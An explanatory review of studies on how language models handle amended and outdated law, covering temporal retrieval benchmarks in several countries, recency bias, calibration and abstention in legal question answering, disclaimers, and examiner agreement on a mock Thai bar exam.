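In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice on February 10, 2025. The tenant objects by email ten days later, and the landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. In 2024 the landlord would have been right, because section 574b of the Civil Code required the objection in writing. Since January 1, 2025 the section has required only text form, which an email satisfies. A model that learned the law before this change may make an outdated-law error, applying the replaced rule and telling the tenant that the objection is invalid.

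In another question, an auditor negligently overlooks serious irregularities and approves a company's accounts on March 10, 2020, causing the company to lose €1.2 million. Section 323 of the Commercial Code now caps the auditor's liability for negligence at €1.5 million for unlisted companies, so the company could now claim the whole loss. But the cap in March 2020 was €1 million, so the company can claim only that amount. An answer of €1.2 million applies the current rule to facts governed by an earlier version, an error called recency bias.

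The two errors need different remedies. Looking up the current statute would correct the answer to the tenant, but it could cause the mistake about the auditor.

### From 697 questions to 312

The six statutes include two tax laws, the Fiscal Code and the Income Tax Act. The others are the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Federal Building Code and the Code of Criminal Procedure. A program picked sections at random, and Gemini 3 Pro compared successive versions of each. If a change affected something substantial, such as a deadline or an amount, the model wrote a case with a suitable date for the facts and a gold answer. The cases include the date but no statement that an older version might apply.

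Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 questions and rejected 385. In some of the rejected questions, the amendment had changed only the wording or did not affect the outcome. Others combined several questions or had legal mistakes in the gold answer. Of the remaining 312, 115 concern amendments made after November 1, 2024, 113 need an old version of one provision, and 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an old version.

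Choosing sections at random avoids famous cases that the models may have memorised. But with such a high rejection rate, some faulty questions probably got through, and Prior and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed. They kept 39 questions that shared an amendment with another question to check whether models answered consistently, but they report no result.

Germany has no official machine-readable database of old consolidated statutes, so the old texts came from buzer.de, a private website. A wrong date or wording on that site could end up in a gold answer. The retrieval methods presumably searched the same texts. If so, they would repeat the mistake and be marked correct.

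### Four ways to answer

Prior and colleagues tested the models in four conditions:

- The model answers alone, from memory.
- The model can search the web. ChatGPT and Claude decided for themselves whether to search and what to look for. DeepSeek had no search tool of its own, so a script ran a Google search and gave it the resulting snippets.
- Similarity search finds the six passages of the statute closest in meaning to the question, and the model receives the full sections they come from.
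- Contents search shows the model the statute's table of contents, and the model chooses which sections to read.

Similarity search and contents search begin the same way. A short program finds the date in the question and removes every version not in force on that date. The model names the statute that applies. In the auditor's case, the filter keeps the version of section 323 with the €1 million cap and removes the one with the €1.5 million cap. The model can still misread the section or fail to select it, but it can't copy the newer cap from the texts it receives.

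### Amendments after the training cutoff

A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, legal basis and choice of version of the statute. On the 115 questions about recent amendments, the models alone averaged 0.08 to 0.21 for reasoning and choice of version. With web search, their averages on the four criteria ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. With date-filtered retrieval, they ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, and results from the retrieval system's two search methods did not differ significantly.

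The table shows the share of answers that got full marks.

| | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, alone | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, contents search | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, similarity search | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, alone | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
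| Claude Sonnet 3.7, contents search | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, similarity search | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

ChatGPT-5.1 alone got 40% of outcomes right but never gave fully correct reasoning. Prior and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. That is only part of the explanation, because the old rule leads to the wrong outcome in these questions, and a model that always applied it correctly would get almost none of them right. Some of the 40% probably comes from mistakes that cancel out. For example, a model could apply the old requirement of "written form", wrongly believe that an email meets it, and so correctly conclude that the tenant's objection was valid. Some may also come from knowledge of the new law, since legislatures usually pass amendments months before they take effect.

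The 0% for reasoning means that no answer earned full marks. Even with the correct statute, only about half of the answers did. ChatGPT-5.1's average reasoning score, about 0.2, is a fairer measure of how badly it did.

Web search hardly helped ChatGPT-5.1 choose the right version of the statute. It may often have answered without searching, but Prior and colleagues don't report how often each model searched.

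### How the design affects the scores

The part on recent amendments needed older models, because newer ones might have learned the amendments in training. This is a sound way to measure outdated-law errors, but it means the web search scores come from models that current ones outperform. The questions will also stop working as a test of outdated law. A model trained in 2026 has probably read that a tenant can object by email, so testing it would need newer amendments.

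The prompt for models working alone was a poor fit because it told them to rely solely on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to reply with a fixed refusal if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions. This was arguably the only way to obey the prompt, but a refusal can't count as a correct outcome. Leaving out the refusals raises its share of correct outcomes from 24% to 30%. On the historical questions that need one provision, the same correction raises Claude Opus 4.5's share from 35% to 45%, which removes most of its gap to ChatGPT-5.2. The correction is far too small to explain the advantage of date-filtered retrieval, and ChatGPT-5.1 did badly without refusing any questions.

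One Gemini model wrote the questions and gold answers, and another graded the responses. None of the tested models was a Gemini, so the judge could not favour its own family, but it may make the same errors about German law as the model that wrote the questions. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers and agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.75. Agreement was lower for models working alone or with web search (0.59 to 0.64) than for date-filtered retrieval (0.73 to 0.81). The grading is reliable enough to support gaps as large as those in the table, but not small differences between methods.

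### Historical questions and web search

In one historical question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then but would have been lawful from August 24 that year. The table shows the share of correct outcomes on the historical questions.

| | Alone | Web search | Contents search | Similarity search |
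|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2, one provision | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several provisions | 43% | 39% | 62% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one provision | 35% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one provision | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27% | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Questions that need several provisions were only slightly harder than those that need one. The average outcome score fell by a statistically significant amount only for ChatGPT-5.2 with similarity search, mostly because the model refused more questions. It refused 11 of 113 questions about one provision and 20 of 84 about several. Among the questions it answered, 80% of outcomes were correct for one provision and 75% for several.

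To look for recency bias, Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 30, 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later questions. The difference was not significant in any other condition. They attribute the gap with web search to search tools that favour recent pages. German sections also usually keep their numbers when the legislature amends them, so a search for section 323 of the Commercial Code will mostly find the current text. But they didn't examine the pages the models found. The web may have fewer pages about law from 2006 than about law from 2018, which would produce the same pattern.

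The split shows that web search helps less with older law, not that it makes a model more likely to apply the current rule. Overall, it had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.5. On questions about one provision, the share of its answers that earned full marks for getting the version of the law right rose from 15% to 63% with web search, close to the 68% and 73% with date-filtered retrieval. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence of recency bias as "mixed".

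### What the date filter adds

Date-filtered retrieval scored better than web search, but it also uses clean statute texts and always searches, so the improvement may not be due to the filter. Prior and colleagues tested the filter separately by removing the date extraction for some questions. They report that accuracy fell substantially, but don't give the scores, the number of questions or the models. Their main practical conclusion, that legal search must filter by date, therefore has the weakest evidence in the paper.

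Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, provide figures for a similar comparison in French tax law. The main rate of corporate tax in France was 33⅓% in 2018 and fell in four steps to 25% in 2022, all under the same article number. The test has 209 questions about less famous figures of this kind, and 11 models answered them in three conditions:

| What the model received | Article and figure both right |
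|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| The versions in force on the date, found by search | 98.3% |

The first two scores are low mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped every question that any model answered correctly in four attempts, and for all but one of the rest, the current text doesn't contain the answer. The scores therefore don't measure how often models are wrong about old tax law in general. The 98.3% is more informative, because it shows that even weaker models can read off the right figure once they have the right version. But finding the article was fairly easy, since 84% of the questions include its number.

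A program marked these answers by checking for the correct article and figure. Cymbler and colleagues criticise the German study for using a model as the judge, because it might accept an outdated figure it had learned in training. The concern is reasonable, but that judge was given the gold answers, and comparing its marks with the legal expert's showed hardly any overall bias.

### Which date counts

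A date filter works only if the system can identify the right date. The German questions make this easy because Gemini built each one around a chosen fact date, but real disputes can stretch over many years. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016 will usually apply the old law, but there are exceptions, such as when the old law had no rule on the point.

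The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if it was the version the court had cited. All nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the new code to a case under the old law.

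This is much stronger evidence of recency bias than the German results, because no search engine was involved. Ignorance of the old law doesn't explain the bias either, because the models were right at least 88% of the time when shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. More reasoning rarely helped, but a short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law applied retroactively often did. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to about 0.1. Even with the reminder, most models got the majority of the old-law provisions wrong.

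### LexKairos: remembering when a statute changed

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested whether models remember the dates themselves. Their benchmark of Chinese law has nine tasks, three of them about the history of statutes:

| Task | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Give the date on which a version took effect | When did the 2009 amendment of the Arbitration Law take effect? | 88% |
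| Name the version in force on a date | Which version of the Arbitration Law applied on March 2, 1998? | 61% |
| Say whether a version was in force on a date | Was the Arbitration Law in force on July 25, 1995? | 93% |

The 93% is for yes-or-no questions, so it is less impressive than it looks. In about 85% of the errors on the second task, the model named the right statute with the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 most often left the label out. The prompt explains that a name without a label means the original version, so if a model knew only the statute's name and gave that, its answer would count as the original version.

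Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its score on the yes-or-no questions from 67% to 91% but didn't help it name the version, probably because a model can compare dates it remembers but can't work out the year of an amendment it doesn't. Recognising a provision, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, is also easier than recalling an exact label. In practice, a database of statutes can supply these dates, so there is little reason to rely on a model's memory for them.

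### Search agents that use dates

A model with a search tool must still include the relevant date in its queries. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to do so. It can search the web and a database of 16 Chinese statutes in all their historical versions, each marked with the period when it was in force. The training rewarded correct answers to questions from different years. On the test questions, the trained agent wrote 502 queries that mentioned a date, compared with between 97 and 227 for ordinary search agents built on the same model.

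One example is an inheritance dispute over events between 2001 and 2004, in which a person left a notarised will and an audio recording with different wishes. The trained agent searched the web and found that notarised wills had lost their priority when the Civil Code took effect in 2021. It then searched the database for the law in force at the time of the events, found the old Inheritance Law, and correctly concluded that the recording could not override the notarised will. The other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite conclusion.

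The benefit for legal answers in general is less clear. The trained agent scored 97 out of 100 at reciting old provisions and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63, but the agent could look up the text while DeepSeek worked from memory. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49 and DeepSeek 48. Those similar averages are a good result for such a small model, but they suggest that most of the measured advantage comes from access to the old texts.

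### Do model judges notice replaced documents?

Some developers add a model judge to catch outdated sources before an answer reaches the user. The judge often receives a record of which documents have replaced others, but such records usually have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) measured what happens when the record omits a replacement. The paper used internet technical standards instead of laws because their publisher keeps an exact record of replacements.

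Four judges checked answers that cited one of 48 replaced standards. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, each caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

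| | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the evidence to catch most of these errors but usually accepted the record without comment. With a warning, three of the four again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer standard had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it had the record alone.

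This matters for legal tools because databases of statutes often lag behind new amendments. It may also matter for benchmarks, since a model judge that relies on an incomplete record might also rely on an outdated reference answer. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, and they cite research in which model judges often ignored wrong reference answers.

Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, with an answer key built by AI. When people checked 60 candidate cases, the key had the wrong outcome in 18, so the team left the Indian test out of their main findings.

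### Gold answers that go out of date

A correct gold answer can also become wrong over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of general knowledge, one of which still gave China as the most populous country. Among questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% of the gold answers were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for an up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of these questions. The figures are approximate, because the program that looked up current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

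Legal benchmarks also become outdated. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked their earlier test of Thai law, which used the statutes of 2024. After two years, 2.3% of its citations were outdated, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. This is much lower than the figures for general-knowledge tests, partly because those tests are older and their percentages count only answers that can change. It is still enough to change a ranking in which models are a point or two apart.

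The researchers also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their gold answers at least in part, but only 10 date every question and 9 record the version of the law. Two of the listed benchmarks grade models on the version, although the researchers say none does. Prior and colleagues score the choice of version separately, and Huang and colleagues require the right version for any credit.

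A new benchmark has 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. Each question includes the date of the decision, the text of the cited sections in force on that date, and the current text. In one case, decided in 2014, a woman claims a social security payment after her sister's death. The law at the time excluded siblings, and an amendment in 2015 added them. The gold answer is still no because the 2014 law applies, and comparing the two texts shows why a model might answer yes.

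The decision date is convenient but can point to the wrong version of a statute, because a court may apply law that was no longer in force when it decided, as the Chinese judgments show. A maintainer should therefore also record the date of the facts and, ideally, the version that the court applied.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also measured how much the wrong version of a section lowers a model's score. Models that received the current text of an amended section instead of the old one lost an average of 0.25 points out of 10. The loss was 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and zero where only the wording had. For repealed sections, which have no current text, the loss was 0.79 points. These losses are far smaller than the gaps in the German and French tests, which used questions chosen because their answers depend on an amendment. In an ordinary court case, most of the marks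 depend on points that the amendment didn't affect.

Many benchmark questions, such as how long a landlord may keep a deposit, give no date for the facts. The simplest fix is to add one, since later amendments will then seldom change the answer. Otherwise, the maintainer should publish the date of the last check and list the provisions behind each gold answer. A program can compare that list with a database of statute versions and flag the questions whose provisions have changed. A lawyer then needs to review only the flagged questions to see whether the new text changes the answer.

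## Whether models signal that they may be wrong

A wrong deadline or tax rate does less harm if the user can see that the answer needs checking. A model can signal doubt by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, or by stating how confident it is. A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. These signs of doubt help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

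### Taking the right answer away

When American judges cite a case, they often add its holding, the point of law it decided, in brackets. In a test called CaseHOLD, the bracketed text is removed from a passage and the model must pick it out of five holdings. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) adds a sixth option to all 5,314 questions, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, it also replaces the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which makes the sixth option correct.

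In one question, a court refuses to create a remedy that in hindsight would have been better for the appellant. Under the replacement holding, a remedy sought too late is no different from a claim raised too late. This holding sounds plausible, and all six ordinary language models that Demir tested picked it.

Demir also tested four decision models, and three of them correctly chose "none". Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026.

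| | Picked a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| **Ordinary language models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
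| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Jev and GPT-6 Luna got almost the same share of questions right, but when none of the holdings was correct, GPT-6 Luna picked one more than twice as often as Jev. A lawyer would usually prefer Jev's errors, because an unnecessary abstention only means some extra research, while a wrong citation can end up in a court filing.

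Jev's lead over Gemini is smaller than in the first column once we also count the wrong holdings each model picked when the right one was on the list. The accuracy figures imply that Jev picked a wrong holding in about 18% of all questions and Gemini in about 19%. Jev also abstained unnecessarily about 955 times, compared with about 150 for Gemini. Jev's main advantage is its price of 3.5 cents per 1,000 questions, compared with 66 cents for Gemini.

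Most of the ordinary models in the test were small and cheap, and those that can reason all ran at a low reasoning setting, so the best current models may abstain more reliably. Demir also points out that the test covers only one way for authority to be missing. In practice, the case provided may have been overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction.

### What a stated confidence of 0.91 is worth

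Before the main study, Demir ran a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 of the questions and stated its confidence in each answer. On questions with no correct holding, it picked one 60% of the time, and its average confidence in those picks was 0.91 out of 1.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

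$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \left| \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k \right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of bins, $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The share of right answers in bin $k$ is $\text{acc}_k$, and the average stated confidence is $\text{conf}_k$. Demir used ten bins, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

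| | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence bin | 60 | 0.95 | 45 (0.75) | 0.20 |
| Low-confidence bin | 40 | 0.60 | 22 (0.55) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, so the stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average.

GPT-6 Luna's ECE in the pilot was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models that answered the same questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, but GPT-6 Luna's confidence of 0.91 in wrong picks leaves little doubt that it was too confident. If its accuracy in the pilot was close to the 62% it reached in the main study, an ECE of 0.29 means that its average confidence over all answers was at most about 0.91, so it was at least as confident in these wrong picks as in its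 answers generally.

A model's confidence can also be useless despite a low ECE. The model in the example got 67 of 100 questions right. If it had stated a confidence of 0.67 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the number to decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence better, warns about this weakness. Conversely, if a model states 0.97 for most right answers and 0.85 for most wrong ones, both numbers may be too high, but they still separate right answers from wrong ones well.

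This may be why a threshold worked in the pilot. When Demir treated every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks fell to about the same level as when a decision model vetoes doubtful answers. Demir doesn't report how many correct answers the threshold removed. Finding the right threshold also requires questions with known answers.

The same threshold can fail completely on another model. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

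| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Rejecting every verdict with a confidence below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors and none of Meta AI's. Some of the errors involved outdated law. The Indian Supreme Court had recalled a 2022 ruling on whether an amendment applied to older contracts, which left the point unsettled, but Meta AI treated it as settled and gave a confidence of 10. The prompt probably raised the confidence scores, because it told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict.

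The four models from 2023 in *Large Legal Fictions* were also overconfident overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. Llama 2 was right only about 12% of the time, so its average confidence must have been around 54%. GPT-4 hallucinated least of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Calibration was also worse for the lower courts, so users with a question about a local court would have had less accurate answers and a less reliable warning that those answers might be wrong.

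### Half of the fire-safety rules

A model that searches for the law may find one provision and miss another that it depends on. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when this happens, using 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety regulations.

One question concerns "windowless" floors, which need extra equipment such as sprinklers. Under a fire-safety decree, a floor is windowless if its openings cover no more than 1/30 of its floor area, but the definition of floor area is in a building decree, which measures from the centre lines of the walls. The question asks which definition of floor area to use. A model given both decrees should choose the centre-line definition rather than abstain, while a model given only the fire-safety decree should choose "Cannot be answered with the given information".

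| | No rules | Part of the rules | All the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 54.4% | 86.1% |
| Exaone 3.5 | 58.4% | 52.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 51.3% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX | 65.1% | 43.0% | 84.5% |

The middle column is the share of questions on which the model correctly abstained. GPT-4o did so 72.1% of the time, but it dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. It also drafted the questions, which may have helped it. Qwen3-32B did slightly better than GPT-4o when given all the rules, but when given only some of them, it answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. A test that always supplies the complete rules would not have shown this difference.

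The columns have to be read together because a model that always abstained would score 100% when given only part of the rules and zero when given all of them. The scores with all the rules also don't show how many errors were unnecessary abstentions.

Some answers marked as failures when a model is given only part of the rules are correct. For example, a model may have learned the centre-line definition in training and choose it without being given the building decree, and that answer is right under Korean law. Marking it as an error is strict but reasonable, because the instructions were to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, and a user could not check the definition against the text supplied. A definition learned in training may also be out of date.

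Chae and colleagues then trained two of the models further on legal texts. Both did better when given no rules or complete rules, but they abstained less often when some of the rules were missing. Companies that build specialised legal models could miss this problem, because a test of legal knowledge would show only the improvement. General models can also abstain too little, as ChatGPT-5.1 did in the German test of recently amended statutes.

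### Asking the same question ten times

Curran and colleagues recorded how many of the ten responses to each question about Los Angeles, London or Sydney were identical. They had set the models to vary as little as possible, but the responses still differed. The more often the most common response appeared, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the hallucination rate fell with every increase in that frequency.

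This figure appears to compare groups of responses rather than single responses. Responses can be grouped by how often they appeared, from once to ten times, and each group has its own hallucination rate. The reported significance levels fit a correlation over about eight to ten such groups. For example, the paper marks GPT-4o's coefficient of −0.60 as significant only at the 10% level, as expected with ten data points. The same coefficient over 300 separate responses would be much stronger evidence of a relationship.

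A correlation across groups can be close to −1 even if repetition barely helps predict whether a single response is wrong. If the hallucination rate fell by one point per group, from 59% for responses that appeared once to 50% for those that appeared ten times, the rank correlation would be exactly −1. But half of the responses that appeared ten times would still be wrong.

Matching responses word for word is also crude, because two responses that give the same deadline and cite the same section count as different if one says "tenant" and the other says "renter". Comparing only the cited section and the rule would probably give a better signal.

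Methods of this kind cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a general question-answering test, a small Llama 3 model gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten in about 12% of its hallucinations. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked what happened in a case after the Supreme Court's decision, tended to reply that the litigation had ended there. The reply was consistent but not always true, because the Court often sends cases back to lower courts. Dahl and colleagues therefore treated contradictions between two answers as proof of an error, but did not treat agreement as proof that an answer was right.

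Outdated law is likely to produce the same kind of error, because a model trained only on the old rule will tend to give the same answer each time.

### What each signal costs and misses

| | Extra cost | Need for labelled data | Errors the model repeats with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Almost none | None to use it, but the user can't adjust how cautious the model is | Missed |
| Stated confidence | A few more words per answer | Needed to set a threshold | Missed |
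| Repeated sampling | Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one | Needed to decide how much agreement is enough | Missed |

Curran and colleagues argue that repeated sampling can be worth the extra computation because people ask few legal questions and each one matters a lot. That is reasonable for a tenant with one dispute, though less so for a firm that checks thousands of citations. Using a model's stated confidence takes much less computation, but the Indian results show that this method has to be tested separately for each model.

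A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. In one of Demir's experiments, a citation from Gemini counted only if pplx-decider chose the same holding. This check added about 1% to the cost and cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The check needs no threshold, but measuring how well it works still takes labelled data.

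Those percentages are shares of all questions, but a lawyer would care more about the share of errors among citations that pass the check. About 24% of Gemini's own citations were wrong. Of those the second model agreed with, between 14% and 17% were still wrong. Different models can make the same mistake, as in the question where all six ordinary models picked the same wrong holding, so a lawyer still has to read the cases.

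Demir also tried to reduce the need for labelled data. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.50. Training it on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, without the correct answers, lowered its ECE to 0.025. A law firm could run such a model on its own hardware to keep client documents private, and use the model's probabilities to estimate how often to expect errors. But the trained model still picked a holding in 31% of the questions where none was correct, about as often as Jev.

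### Do disclaimers carry any information?

The signal most users see is a disclaimer, such as advice to consult a lawyer. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on legal problems taken from US court cases. The models referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81% of responses, but the share ranged from 39% for one of OpenAI's chat models to 96% for Gemma 2, a small model from Google. For the typical model, the referral rate fell by about 13 percentage points between the first and second reply in a conversation, although the later requests were no less serious.

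A warning that appears on almost every answer barely helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and adds the warning to 96% of its answers. Even if every answer without the warning were right, 58% of the answers with it would be right, close to the 60% for all answers. Advice to see a lawyer can still be good even if it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong, since a lawyer can act for the user and ask about facts that the chatbot missed.

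Disclaimers also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that models recommended a professional in 95% of answers about mental health when the user was a patient or caregiver, but in only 66% when a clinician asked about the same cases. This difference makes sense as advice, but it reflects the reader's needs more than the risk of error. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025, and disclaimers were rarer in models that diagnosed more accurately. Disclaimers may therefore help distinguish one model from another, but this is of little use to somebody using only one.

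Hedging, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", is a slightly better sign of error because it varies from answer to answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Someone using hedging to tell a randomly chosen wrong answer from a randomly chosen right one would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test on medical scanners, hedging did no better than chance. Neither test focused on law, and legal answers may contain more hedges because lawyers write that way.

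A more useful warning would name what could make the answer wrong, such as an assumption that California law applies or that the tenancy began after July 2024, so that the user could check it. Such warnings seem to be rare. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from a question, the models asked for it about a third of the time. Of the 471 answers they gave anyway, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

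## How far examiners agree when they mark the same legal answer

Many of the scores in the preceding sections depend on someone judging whether a written answer was good enough. If qualified examiners give the same answer very different marks, a model's score depends partly on who marked it. Measuring how much examiners disagree requires several of them to mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks.

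### Eight models among the candidates

For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) held a mock Thai bar exam. In the first phase, 42 law students and practitioners wrote essays by hand on three questions of partnership and company law. Eight models answered the same questions, and the researchers copied their answers into the same kind of booklet. The three examiners, all trained by the Thai Bar Council, did not know that some candidates were models. They had written the questions and reference answers beforehand, so no model could have seen this material in training.

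The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 points each, one fewer than the best person, while Grok 4.1 Fast got 8. The usual pass mark is 15. The paper reports that two of the eight models passed, but by its own scores three did, because GPT-5.4 Pro got 16. The models' pass rate was therefore 38%, compared with 36% for the people.

Each examiner had marked a different question, so these scores don't show whether the examiners would agree. In the second phase, all three therefore marked the same 15 answers, which came from five of the candidates. Another 26 models, acting as judges, also marked these answers. The examiners and models all worked from the question, the gold answer, the official marking rules and the candidate's answer. The researchers deliberately skipped the usual trial round, in which examiners compare their standards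 before they start.

### Marking rules with two axes

The Bar Council's rules combine judgements of whether the candidate's conclusion matches the gold answer and how good the reasoning is.

| Reasoning | Conclusion differs | Conclusion matches |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | – | 5–6 |
| Good | 2–4 | 7–8 |
| Very good | – | 9–10 |

Under the rules, a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns more marks than a right one with unusable reasoning. The rules don't define "good" or "unusable", but examiners can usually decide by checking whether the candidate used the decisive sections of the code, which the gold answer names. The rules don't cover a candidate who reaches the right conclusion and gives roughly the right reason but never cites the decisive section.

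This gap didn't affect two of the three questions. On the ten answers to those two, alpha was 0.75 both among the three examiners and among the three models studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. On the remaining question, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which means they agreed less than chance would predict. Three of its five answers caused the disagreement.

In the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the models' average marks for the 12 undisputed answers ranged from 4.7 to 7.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. These figures don't support the paper's claim that all 29 human and model raters agreed on the undisputed answers.

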